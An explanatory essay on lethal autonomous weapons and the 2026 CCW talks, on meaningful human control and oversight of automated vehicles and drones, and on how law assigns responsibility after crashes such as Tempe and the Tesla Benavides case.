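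On 4 September 2026 a group of government experts agreed on what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS). The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states that restricts particular kinds of weapon. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the definition covers weapons and other technology that operate together and can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system", resulting in loss of life.

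Whether a system meets the definition depends on what it can do. Shortly before the group adopted the definition by consensus, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said for the record that the designers' purpose and the system's main function do not matter, according to a United Nations transcript. On that reading, a drone with a hunting mode seems to count as a LAWS even if its operators always choose targets by hand.

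In den Bosch also explained who has to select the targets. If the people planning or carrying out an attack pick a particular enemy formation, they have determined the group of targets themselves. If they name only a category, such as tanks, and the system works out which objects to attack, the system is a LAWS. Humans still choose the category, but they do so before anyone knows which tanks the drone will find or who will be standing next to them.

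EJIL: Talk! points out that the new wording can leave it unclear which parts belong to a weapon "system." Earlier drafts covered only "functionally integrated" components, which suggested parts that a weapon needs in order to work. The adopted version requires only that the parts operate together. In a military network, one sensor may find a target, a distant computer may confirm it and any of several weapons may attack it, so the parts involved can change from one attack to the next. It could then be hard for governments to decide which parts need a legal review, and for commanders to decide which operator was supposed to be supervising the attack.

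### When jamming cuts the link

A civil operator plans for a lost radio link by choosing in advance where the drone will go. In combat, a drone that turned back whenever it lost its signal would rarely reach a defended target, because the enemy jams radio signals most heavily around what it wants to protect. Designers therefore have a strong reason to let the drone finish the attack by itself.

The war in Ukraine shows how strong the incentive to automate drones is. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation had raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. At the higher rates, an army needs fewer than one and a half drones per hit on average, instead of five to ten. The figures are rough because Bondar relied heavily on people in Ukraine's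 armed forces and drone industry, some of whom have products to promote. But even half that improvement would be hard for an army short of drones and pilots to refuse. People still generally chose the targets in the systems Bondar described.

Three months later, on 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked bombers at air bases deep inside Russia with drones it had smuggled in on lorries. The service later said that some of the drones had lost their signal and switched to artificial intelligence, which took them along a planned route to a designated target. The planners had chosen the bases and the aircraft well in advance. This was real human control, but it was unusually easy to exercise because a parked bomber was unlikely to change between the planners' decision and the drone's arrival.

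Most targets are less stable. If a drone flying at 25 metres per second loses its link to the operator 500 metres from a vehicle, it takes another 20 seconds to reach it. In that time the crew may climb out and surrender, or the software may start tracking another vehicle that has passed in front of the first. The operator's decision may have been right at the time, but nobody can withdraw it once the link is lost. If the drone loses its link 10 kilometres away, it flies without human control for nearly seven minutes.

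The drone's behavior when it can't find the chosen vehicle matters even more. If it crashes or disarms itself, a person has still selected every target it can hit. If it looks for another vehicle of the same type, the software is now selecting the target, and the operator may not know it.

Operators can keep control despite jamming if the drone trails a thin optical fibre, which carries video and commands without radio. Both armies fly such drones, and the operator can call off the attack until the last moment. The fibre limits the drone's range and can snag or break. Each drone also needs its own pilot, so an army that wants one soldier to launch dozens will want autonomy even where nobody is jamming.

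### The Patriot shootdowns

A link to the drone and a human veto may still provide little control. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. The Patriot is a ground-based air defence system whose software tracks and classifies objects in the sky. It can fire on the crew's order, or automatically unless the crew stops it.

On 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when the Patriot software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars and would therefore threaten the battery itself. The Tornado's identification equipment, which should have answered the battery's electronic challenge, had apparently failed. The British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing both men in the aircraft.

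The crew had the authority to hold fire but little reason to use it. Part of their communications equipment had not arrived, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The software used broad criteria to identify anti-radiation missiles, and the crew's training had focused on recognising threats in general, with little on spotting false alarms. If they had held fire and the missile had been real, it would have hit them.

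On 2 April another Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes how the system reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers made ready, apparently without intending to fire yet. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready, although the people involved seem to have believed that they could still decide whether to fire.

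A US Defense Science Board task force concluded in 2005 that the Patriot's operation had been largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That made sense for a war with many incoming missiles, but the 2003 Iraq war had nine ballistic missile attacks in 30 days and about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. If the software mistook just one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its missile warnings would be wrong. A crew trained on simulated attacks, where almost every warning is real, would not expect so many false alarms.

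The operators who shot down the Tornado and killed its crew had a minute to decide. They saw the same radar track as the software, and their link to people with better information was broken. A working data link to headquarters might have saved the Tornado, but requiring a human to press the button would not have, because a human did press it.

### The American directive

The main US policy on such weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban LAWS or require a person to approve each target. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, explains that the judgement can lie in broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon.

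The directive requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them. Exceptions include supervised systems that defend bases or ships against attacks too fast for a person to handle. A weapon must also be designed to finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for further instructions. Under the 2012 version, if a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle lost communications, it was not to choose targets that an operator had not already selected.

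The weak point is the word "appropriate". US officials defend it by saying that no single level of human involvement suits every weapon, and they have a point, since a ship's gun firing at an incoming missile needs different rules from a drone searching a town for enemy soldiers. But unless the policy states a level for each case, an outsider can't tell whether a commander has fallen short. The Patriot crew might well have met the standard, because they had a minute to decide and the power to refuse.

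This ambiguity became a commercial dispute in early 2026, when the Pentagon wanted its AI suppliers to permit all lawful uses of their models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, refused to drop its exclusions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. It argued that current models were not reliable enough to run such weapons. In late February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic went to court. The Pentagon questioned whether a private company should be able to restrict what the military may lawfully do, and Anthropic responded that a supplier knows the limits of its own product.

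OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon at about the same time and published part of the wording. The contract, which cites Directive 3000.09, bars OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. But the directive calls for appropriate human judgement and does not require a person to control each attack. The clause therefore forbids very little unless another rule requires human control in a particular case.

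### The measures in the Geneva text

The Geneva experts tried to specify what humans should contribute. They started from international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict), which requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain, and take precautions. These duties fall on people, so someone has to know enough about an attack to carry them out.

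GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft that the experts revised in 2026, contains the fullest public list of measures. It called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and named ways to achieve it. The examples in the table are invented and involve a drone that hunts tanks.

| Measure in the December 2025 draft | Example |
|---|---|
| Limit the types of target | Tanks, but not lorries |
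| Limit the duration | 20 minutes |
| Limit the area | One valley that soldiers have watched all morning |
| Limit the number of engagements | Two attacks |
| No significant change of mission parameters without a human | The drone cannot extend its search to the next valley |
| Timely deactivation, or a mechanism by which the weapon disables itself | The drone disarms itself after 20 minutes |

The limit on engagements works even if the software fails completely, because a drone limited to two attacks can make only two even if it mistakes every tractor for a tank. Limits on time and area keep the drone to the period and place that the commander's information covers. If soldiers saw no civilians in the valley at noon, their report is useful for judging an attack at 12:20 but much less useful the next morning.

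All these limits depend on the measure about mission parameters. The draft mentioned real-time machine learning, in which software keeps adjusting itself during the mission. If the software can extend its own search area, the commander sets only the initial limit.

The draft's deactivation measure doesn't guarantee control over jammed drones. It joined its two options, a remote off switch and an onboard mechanism, with "and/or", so a state could comply by providing only the remote switch. A drone that has lost its link can't receive the order to switch off. Only the onboard mechanism, which a person has to set before launch, gives anyone control over that drone.

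### What the negotiators took out

The group adopts texts only by consensus, so any government can block a sentence. Several of the more demanding ones disappeared during 2026.

The December draft would have restricted lethal autonomous weapons systems to attacking military objects. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross noted that this restriction had been removed by the summer and asked for it to be restored. It wanted to limit targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use or location. A civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be carrying commuters by the time the drone arrives. A tank's status is much less likely to change, so this is one of the few proposed rules that would reduce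 the danger of a long gap between the human decision and the strike.

Under another paragraph, states were not to make, acquire or transfer LAWS that nobody could use lawfully, except small numbers for training and developing countermeasures. In den Bosch removed it on 3 September, which Austria and Brazil regretted. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already have.

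The limit on changing mission parameters seems to have been dropped or weakened at the very end. On the evening of the adoption, Turkey was still stating for the record that one paragraph did not rule out autonomous functions within parameters a person had already authorised. The following week, in the debate transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, France said the report lacked limits on a system's power to modify its mission parameters and legal reviews of modified systems. The United States agreed that the group needed more time to settle when and how states should review modifications. Software updates can change how every drone of a type identifies targets, so a single review before the first drone enters service could soon be out of date.

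Even the central phrase changed. In September, delegates describing the final text used the phrase "control and human judgment", in which "human" no longer clearly applies to "control". Turkey said that neither term creates a legal standard beyond existing law or requires constant direct control of a weapon. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

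The surviving text still gives the experts more than they had before. In den Bosch told the same debate that the report contains an agreed definition, prohibitions, a requirement for control and human judgement with an explanation of how people exercise them, and measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life. The United States, which had long resisted fixed definitions, praised both the definition and the paragraphs on the human role.

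### Should there be a treaty?

Almost every government in the debate accepts that the law of armed conflict applies to lethal autonomous weapons systems, but governments disagree about whether that law is specific enough. Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, and that each state should decide for itself what form human control takes. Austria answered that this would produce many national interpretations and undermine the law.

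Austria has the stronger argument here. The duty to take precautions is binding, but it does not specify whether a commander may let a drone search for 20 minutes or two days, and two careful lawyers could easily disagree. A treaty may not settle the matter, however, because a phrase such as "context-appropriate" would leave much the same room for disagreement as the Pentagon's "appropriate". A treaty would add precision only if it contained the kind of limits that negotiators have been deleting.

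Russia also argued that LAWS could make war less harmful. This is possible in principle, because software does not panic or take revenge, and a more accurate weapon may kill fewer bystanders. But nobody has published data on these weapons comparable to Waymo's crash data, with a count of errors, a measure of exposure and a human benchmark. Armies have little reason to release such figures, which their enemies would likely dispute, so the claim may stay untested for a long time.

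The ICRC's strongest case is for a complete ban on weapons that target people. It finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which they would not risk attacking civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. A soldier who has given up may look almost the same on camera as one who is about to shoot. The ICRC also fears that police forces and armed groups would acquire the weapons. Software may learn to recognise surrender, which could weaken the case for a permanent ban. A treaty could allow for that with a scheduled review, although better software would not remove the worry about misuse.

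India objected that new rules might stigmatise the technology or hold back legitimate research, and that states face different threats. The first objection is easier to meet, because a limit on how long an armed drone may search does not restrict a delivery drone's navigation software. The second is harder, because a country that expects to face heavy jamming and a larger enemy gives up more by accepting such limits than a country at peace does. It may also doubt that its enemy will respect them.

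Compliance would also be difficult to check. Inspectors can count missiles, but a software update might turn a remotely piloted drone into a LAWS overnight, because the Geneva definition depends on capability. Supporters of a treaty can reply that some arms rules have worked without much inspection. The same convention has banned blinding laser weapons since the 1990s, and armies have largely complied. However, drones that can operate despite jamming are much more useful than blinding lasers ever were.

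By August 2026 more than 70 states, including 66 members of the convention, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. Brazil had made a similar statement on behalf of 42 countries a year earlier, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the September report did not reflect all the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiations. Some of the countries most able to build the weapons are among the most reluctant to negotiate.

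Treaty supporters could go ahead without the main military powers, as the countries that banned anti-personnel landmines did in 1997. South Africa and South Korea warned in September against moving the talks elsewhere, even though South Africa wants a negotiating mandate. A treaty without the main military powers could be much stricter, but it would not bind the armies whose drones are the main concern.

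### The decision of 21 November 2026

The convention's members met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the experts' report. Early on Saturday 21 November, they agreed to begin the "elaboration" of an international instrument on LAWS over the next two years. The conference's president, Julien Thöni, said some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026).

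Jurist, a legal news service, reports that the expert group will draft the text in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should become a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The United States had preferred voluntary norms, and Russia had maintained that existing law was enough. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had led the push for a binding protocol, and Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported one or were open to it. Because the decision required consensus, that support was not enough to secure a binding protocol.

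Thöni and the Swiss foreign ministry called the result a significant step forward. Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down", and the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules that would preserve "meaningful human control". This is the idea that a weapon should respond to human reasons and that someone should be fairly responsible for what it does. Both descriptions of the result are accurate, because the experts now have a mandate to write an instrument, but no government has promised to be bound by it.

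The decision also leaves open which weapons the law forbids and which it allows under regulation. Thöni said the work ahead should establish this. The experts will therefore have to return to whether a LAWS may target people, attack objects that are only temporarily military, or change its own mission, and any one of the 128 members can block agreement on the answers.

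## When is human control more than nominal, and who answers when it fails?

Diplomats and campaigners used the phrase "meaningful human control" for years without agreeing on what makes control meaningful. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gave it a definition that also applies to self-driving cars.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people are responsible for ordinary actions. The theory requires that the process leading to an action be able to respond to strong reasons for acting differently, and that it be the person's own. A phobia that keeps someone indoors however badly a neighbour outside needs help fails the first requirement, and a way of deciding instilled by brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process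 through which people act, and they adapt both requirements to cover it.

### Tracking and tracing

A system "tracks" human reasons if it would behave differently when the relevant reasons or facts were different. A good record isn't enough to show this. One image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

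The Waymo car that passed a school bus in Austin shows how tracking can fail on the road. The car first stopped for the bus, which suggests that it was responding to the right reason. After the remote agent gave a wrong answer, the car acted on that answer instead of responding to the bus.

A vehicle can be under human control when it responds to the reasons of people other than its occupant. A passenger who is late for work may want the car to pass a bus, but a car that stays behind the bus is still under human control because it follows a rule that legislators made. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that automated cars should obey all the traffic rules and some unwritten conventions, but not an individual driver's own interpretation of them. They accept that people may disagree about whose reasons matter in a given case. A stationary robotaxi may keep its passenger safe while blocking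 a fire crew that needs to get past.

The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the machine to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that commanders will use it properly, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The weapon fails the condition because no single person has both kinds of understanding.

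Tracing can lead back to a decision made long before the harm. A drunk driver may be unable to drive well at the moment of a crash, but is still responsible for choosing to drink and drive. Similarly, engineers who chose a setting months earlier may be the ones who answer for a robotaxi's behaviour.

Engineers' understanding of a system can also go out of date. When Waymo had few cars, it introduced checks that required them to ask a remote agent about dark traffic lights, and its engineers presumably understood the effects. After the fleet had grown by hundreds of cars, the same checks helped to block streets during the San Francisco power cut. A company may therefore satisfy the tracing condition with a small fleet and stop satisfying it as the fleet grows, even if nobody changes the relevant code.

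### Why a hand on the wheel is not enough

Zoox's robotaxi has no steering wheel, but it could still be under meaningful human control without the passenger doing anything. It would have to respond to traffic law, pedestrians and emergency crews, and someone at the company would have to understand its limits and accept responsibility for putting it on the road.

A driver can also have a hand on the wheel without much control in this sense. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged, when he dropped his phone. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), a court brief supporting Tesla, describes him searching for it with one hand, steering with the other, and pressing the accelerator. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked Chevrolet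 Tahoe. The crash killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

McGee had far more physical control than any robotaxi passenger. But while he was looking for his phone, neither he nor the car responded to the stop sign. His responsibility is easy to establish, since he chose to look away from the road. A lawsuit addressed whether Tesla was also responsible.

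### What engineers and overseers need

Tracking and tracing are too general to guide the design of a car, so *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2022) turns them into four properties that a design team can work towards.

A "moral operational design domain" adds values and social norms to the usual list of roads, speeds and weather, and the machine must stay within it. A street where firefighters are working may be within a robotaxi's ordinary operational design domain because it is dry, mapped and well lit, but the car still shouldn't be there.

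People and the machine also need compatible representations of the situation. These were missing in Austin, because the car couldn't interpret the agent's "No".

Responsibility should match a person's ability and authority to control the system. If a remote agent can only answer the question on the screen, it would be unfair to hold that agent responsible for everything the car does next.

The last property is an explicit link between the machine's actions and the actions of people who know they are responsible. For a robotaxi, the link could include a record of who approved the rule that made the car drive on and what tests they had seen.

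Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues illustrate the properties with an imaginary car that can complete a whole trip by itself. The manufacturer advertises the car's autonomy, but the driver must supervise it constantly, and the car does not check whether the driver is doing so. Three years later, a jury in Miami considered similar complaints about McGee's Tesla.

Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024) examined what a human overseer needs to be effective. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises their answer as four conditions, all of which the overseer must meet.

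| Condition | What the overseer must have | A case where it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The means to intervene | The flight instructor who could only shout over the radio at an unconscious F-16 student |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge to recognise a risk and reduce it | The Patriot crew that shot down a Tornado without a wider picture of the airspace |
| Self-control | Command of their own actions, so not exhausted or drunk | A drunk driver supervising a Level 2 car |
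| Fitting intentions | The motivation to do the job properly | The safety driver in Tempe, who set a television show playing before the drive |

All four are necessary, so more of one can't make up for the lack of another. A larger stop button would not have helped the Patriot crew, and a better view of the road would not have helped the driver in Tempe. Different failures therefore need different remedies, such as controls, information, rest breaks or supervision.

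Meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee a right answer. The agent in Austin could hold the car back and had live video of the bus, and nothing published so far suggests the agent was impaired or careless. A company therefore needs to measure its overseers' error rates as well as check their working conditions.

### Three objections

Critics say that meaningful human control is too vague to apply. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, quotes Merel Ekelhof's complaint that abstract concepts are of little use if they ignore the context in which people must apply them. Calvert replies that researchers have begun to measure it. In one method for automated cars, evaluators estimate how much meaningful control each person involved can exert, from the driver to more distant people, and then combine the estimates into a score for tracing.

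A score like this can help a company compare two designs, but it depends on evaluators' judgements, such as how well a typical owner understands Autopilot. Tracking is easier to test. Engineers can run the same simulated street twice, once with the bus's stop arms out and once with them folded, and see whether the car behaves differently. They can then repeat both runs with a false answer from the remote agent. These tests can show whether the car responds to the facts people have chosen, but not which facts ought to matter.

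In a 2022 paper on government algorithms, Ben Green argued that oversight policies rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively, when people often can't do what the policies expect of them. Research on vigilance and automation bias raises the same doubt about whether people can effectively oversee cars and drones.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can accept most of Green's criticism. They want designers to find out whether drivers are able and motivated, in practice, to do their part, and to change the training or the division of work if they aren't. On their account, an official who appoints an overseer without such evidence has not secured meaningful human control. Green's criticism still applies to any law that requires "human oversight" without saying how to test it. He would require agencies to produce evidence that a form of oversight works before they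 rely on it.

Green also warned, in a passage quoted by Wilson and colleagues, that human oversight policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability for any harms that result". Wilson and colleagues point out that some rights under European data protection law apply only to decisions based "solely on automated processing". An organisation might therefore avoid the duties tied to those rights by adding a person who approves nearly everything.

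The principle that responsibility should match ability and authority is good in theory. If courts and regulators followed it, a company would gain nothing by naming a powerless overseer, because responsibility would stay with whoever had the power. But courts have to apply existing law, and criminal law in particular tends to focus on individual wrongdoing.

### Responsibility gaps and moral crumple zones

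In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn would create a "responsibility gap". If a machine's behaviour depends on what it has learned since leaving the factory, its maker may be unable to predict that behaviour and its operator unable to control it, in which case blaming either would be unfair. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. He concluded that neither the programmer, the commanding officer nor the machine could fairly be held responsible for a war crime. Punishing the machine would make no sense, he argued, because it can't suffer.

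Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account of ownership suggests a reply. Somebody who settles an important matter by tossing a coin can't blame the coin, because they knew the result would be random and chose to rely on it. Likewise, a commander who releases a weapon knowing it is unpredictable is responsible for taking that risk. If the manufacturer had assured the commander the weapon was reliable, much of the responsibility would move to the manufacturer. If everyone took proper care and something still went wrong that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, people usually call it an accident. The victim still needs compensation, but society can provide it without finding someone to blame.

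Criminal law may leave a wider gap. *Are Programmers in or out of Control* (Marta Bo, 2024) examines when a programmer could be guilty of a crime such as negligent homicide. Guilt depends largely on whether the programmer could foresee the risk and whether dealing with it was part of the job. A programmer might be guilty if the harm came from a badly designed algorithm, but probably not if it came from another firm's mislabelled training data or a pedestrian who unexpectedly slipped into the road. When hundreds of people share the work, a company could have all the knowledge it needed to prevent a death while no single employee knew enough to be guilty.

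Blame may also fall on the wrong person, a danger the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described in 2019. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In what she called a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

### The Tempe conviction

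After the Uber crash in Tempe, prosecutors ended their criminal investigation of the company in March 2019, as Bo reports, and later charged the safety driver. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of the victim's family within weeks of the crash.

The Uber case is a poor example of Matthias's responsibility gap, because the causes were mostly foreseeable. People at Uber could understand the effects of their choices about braking and staffing, and the software's failure to allow for pedestrians outside crosswalks didn't result from unexpected behavior learned on the road.

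Elish's idea fits better, though not completely. An attentive driver could probably have prevented the crash, so the safety driver had real power, and she chose not to watch the road. Her conviction was reasonable on those facts. But Uber had put her in a job that people do badly, rarely checked on her and removed safeguards that might have compensated. She was the only person convicted, although the National Transportation Safety Board had found that Uber's failings contributed to the crash.

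Part of the explanation is that criminal and civil law have different requirements. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that some forms of civil liability require only a fairly simple causal link, while criminal guilt usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. These conditions are easier to establish for a driver recorded on video than for a company whose decisions involved many people over several years.

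### The Benavides verdict

Civil law also lets a jury divide fault. In August 2025, jurors in Miami found McGee 67 per cent responsible for the Key Largo crash and Tesla 33 per cent. McGee was not a defendant because he had already settled with the plaintiffs, as Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) explains. The jury set compensatory damages at $129 million, and Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, which brought Tesla's total to about $243 million.

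The plaintiffs argued that the car lacked a geofence to stop drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check whether the driver was watching, and automatic braking for hazards outside its lane. According to Michigan Public (2025), Tesla's lawyer pointed out that McGee had driven through the same intersection 30 or 40 times without crashing, and argued that the dropped phone was the only cause.

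The phone was clearly a cause of the crash, but it may not have been the only one. It is less clear whether McGee would have kept looking for it if he had not been relying on Autopilot. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* argues that he believed the system would prevent a crash, and blames Tesla's marketing for that belief. If that belief is why he kept looking, a geofence could have saved Benavides Leon by making it obvious to McGee that he was driving without Autopilot, but it would have made no difference if he would have reached for the phone in any car.

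Tesla's supporters have a reasonable point about standards, since Florida law judges a 2019 car by what was technically possible in 2019. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that none of the three features was industry custom then, and that braking for objects outside the lane could cause false alarms and rear-end collisions. The same trade-off led Uber to delay its braking in Tempe. The argument is weaker for the other two features. General Motors had sold a hands-free system since 2017 that worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to monitor the driver, so both features were feasible, even if few cars had them.

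The trial judge, Beth Bloom, upheld the verdict in February 2026. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. In July the attorneys general of those three states asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. Under that limit, Tesla would owe about $128 million in punitive damages and $170 million in all. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) listed the appeal as pending in August.

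If the verdict survives, it will be strong evidence that a human driver doesn't always take all the blame. The jury put most of the fault on McGee, as Tesla wanted, but still made the company pay for its share. The plaintiffs struggled to get the evidence, though. Electrek reports that the trial judge sanctioned Tesla after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist. Tracing a machine's behaviour to the people responsible is much harder when the manufacturer controls the records.

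### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

British law tries to settle before a crash who will be responsible for it. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company that wants its car to count as self-driving must apply for authorisation. The car has to be able to travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it in case they need to step in. The Act also requires the government to write safety principles that aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver.

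The company behind the car becomes its "authorised self-driving entity" and must make sure the car continues to meet the test. If somebody sits where they could take control, the Act calls that person the "user-in-charge". While the car drives itself, the user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for how it drives, for example if it speeds or runs a red light. They remain responsible for other things, such as being fit to drive.

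The immunity can end after the car issues a "transition demand", which tells the user-in-charge to take control within a set period. Once that period is over, they are responsible for the driving again. The period must be long enough for them to prepare, and the car must be able to cope safely if they don't respond. Drivers can need more than half a minute to steady their steering after a takeover, so if regulators allow too short a period, users could become responsible before they can steer steadily.

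A robotaxi carrying only passengers has no user-in-charge. A licensed operator has to oversee the journey and respond to problems, and the passengers have no driving duties.

If an authorised company's car drives badly, however, the company isn't prosecuted as a driver could be. Regulators can instead fine it, order it to put things right, or suspend or withdraw its authorisation. The company can be prosecuted if it gives false safety information or withholds information it should have provided, and the penalties are heavier if the offence is connected with a death or serious injury. The risk of prosecution gives people inside the company a strong personal reason to know what the car can do and to be honest about it, which is close to what the tracing condition requires.

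A 2018 Act covers compensation separately. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The victim doesn't first have to prove that the software was defective. In the Benavides case, by contrast, the appeal was still undecided more than seven years after the crash.

But the British scheme would not have protected either McGee or the safety driver in Tempe. Both had to watch the road, so neither car would have counted as self-driving, and both people would have remained ordinary drivers in law. The Act does restrict marketing that could mislead people into thinking an unauthorised car drives itself, which addresses one of the complaints against Tesla. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so no court has yet tested how well it divides responsibility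 after a death.

### An experiment on support tools and blame

The design of an overseer's screen can change how responsible that person feels. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone. Each person watched ten flights with a problem such as bad weather, and had up to seven seconds to choose what the drone should do. The screen always showed six actions. One group could choose any of them, while for the other groups a support tool greyed out some as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. People could also reject every option.

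A correct action was always available in the first nine flights, but in the tenth every action led to a crash. The researchers then asked participants how much they agreed that they had been responsible for the crash.

People left with one option felt less responsible than those left with two, four or six, who didn't differ significantly from one another. Even two options were therefore enough to preserve the feeling of responsibility. People with one option also chose better and faster, but leaving two or four options didn't improve decisions significantly compared with leaving all six, so the tool improved decisions only when it in effect made them. Although people with one option felt less responsible, they did not hold the developer more responsible.

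The participants were not trained overseers, and no real drone crashed. The study also measured how responsible people felt, which can differ from how responsible they were. On the tenth flight, neither people with six options nor people with one could have saved the drone, but those with six felt more responsible for losing it.

A company could exploit this by giving its overseers a useless second option, which would make them feel responsible for the result without giving them any more control over it. Faas and colleagues call such options "pseudo-choices" and agree with Sterz and colleagues that they should not satisfy a legal requirement for human oversight. The option to reject everything was probably a pseudo-choice, since it could not get the drone out of trouble, and people used it in fewer than 2 per cent of their decisions.

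## What would an explicit norm for human and machine decisions have to contain?

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo plane were flying towards the same point above Überlingen, a German town on Lake Constance. The Tupolev was carrying 69 people, most of them children, from Moscow to Barcelona, and the Boeing had two pilots aboard. The Swiss controller responsible for that airspace noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the crew received an automatic cockpit warning to climb.

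The warning came from the traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS). The TCAS units in two nearby aircraft exchange radio signals to choose opposite manoeuvres. In this case, the Boeing's crew received an instruction to descend and the Tupolev's crew an instruction to climb. The Boeing's crew obeyed. In the Tupolev, the co-pilot pointed out the instruction to climb, and another pilot answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, whose screen did not show TCAS instructions, repeated his order to descend. Both aircraft descended and collided 36 seconds after the first TCAS instructions, killing all 71 people on board.

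The rules did not clearly settle whether the crew should obey the controller or TCAS. German investigators found in 2004 that the international rules on TCAS, and the manuals based on them, were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev operator's manual described the controller's instructions as the most important protection and TCAS as an extra aid, while other guidance warned pilots not to manoeuvre against TCAS. In a similar earlier case, in January 2001, a Japan Airlines crew followed a controller's order to descend, contrary to its TCAS instruction, and narrowly missed another of the airline's jets. About 100 people were hurt.

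The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for aviation standards, changed its procedures in 2003. A crew must now follow TCAS at once, even against a controller's order, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to a TCAS instruction. They tell the controller as soon as they can, and the controller must then not try to change the aircraft's path until the crew reports that the conflict is over.

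The controller may sometimes be right and TCAS wrong, for example because TCAS can't detect an aircraft without a working transponder, the radio device that answers its signals. But if each crew decided for itself which instruction was better, both might descend again. A fixed priority lets each crew rely on what the other will do. The priority applies only to this decision, and controllers still assign routes and heights the rest of the time.

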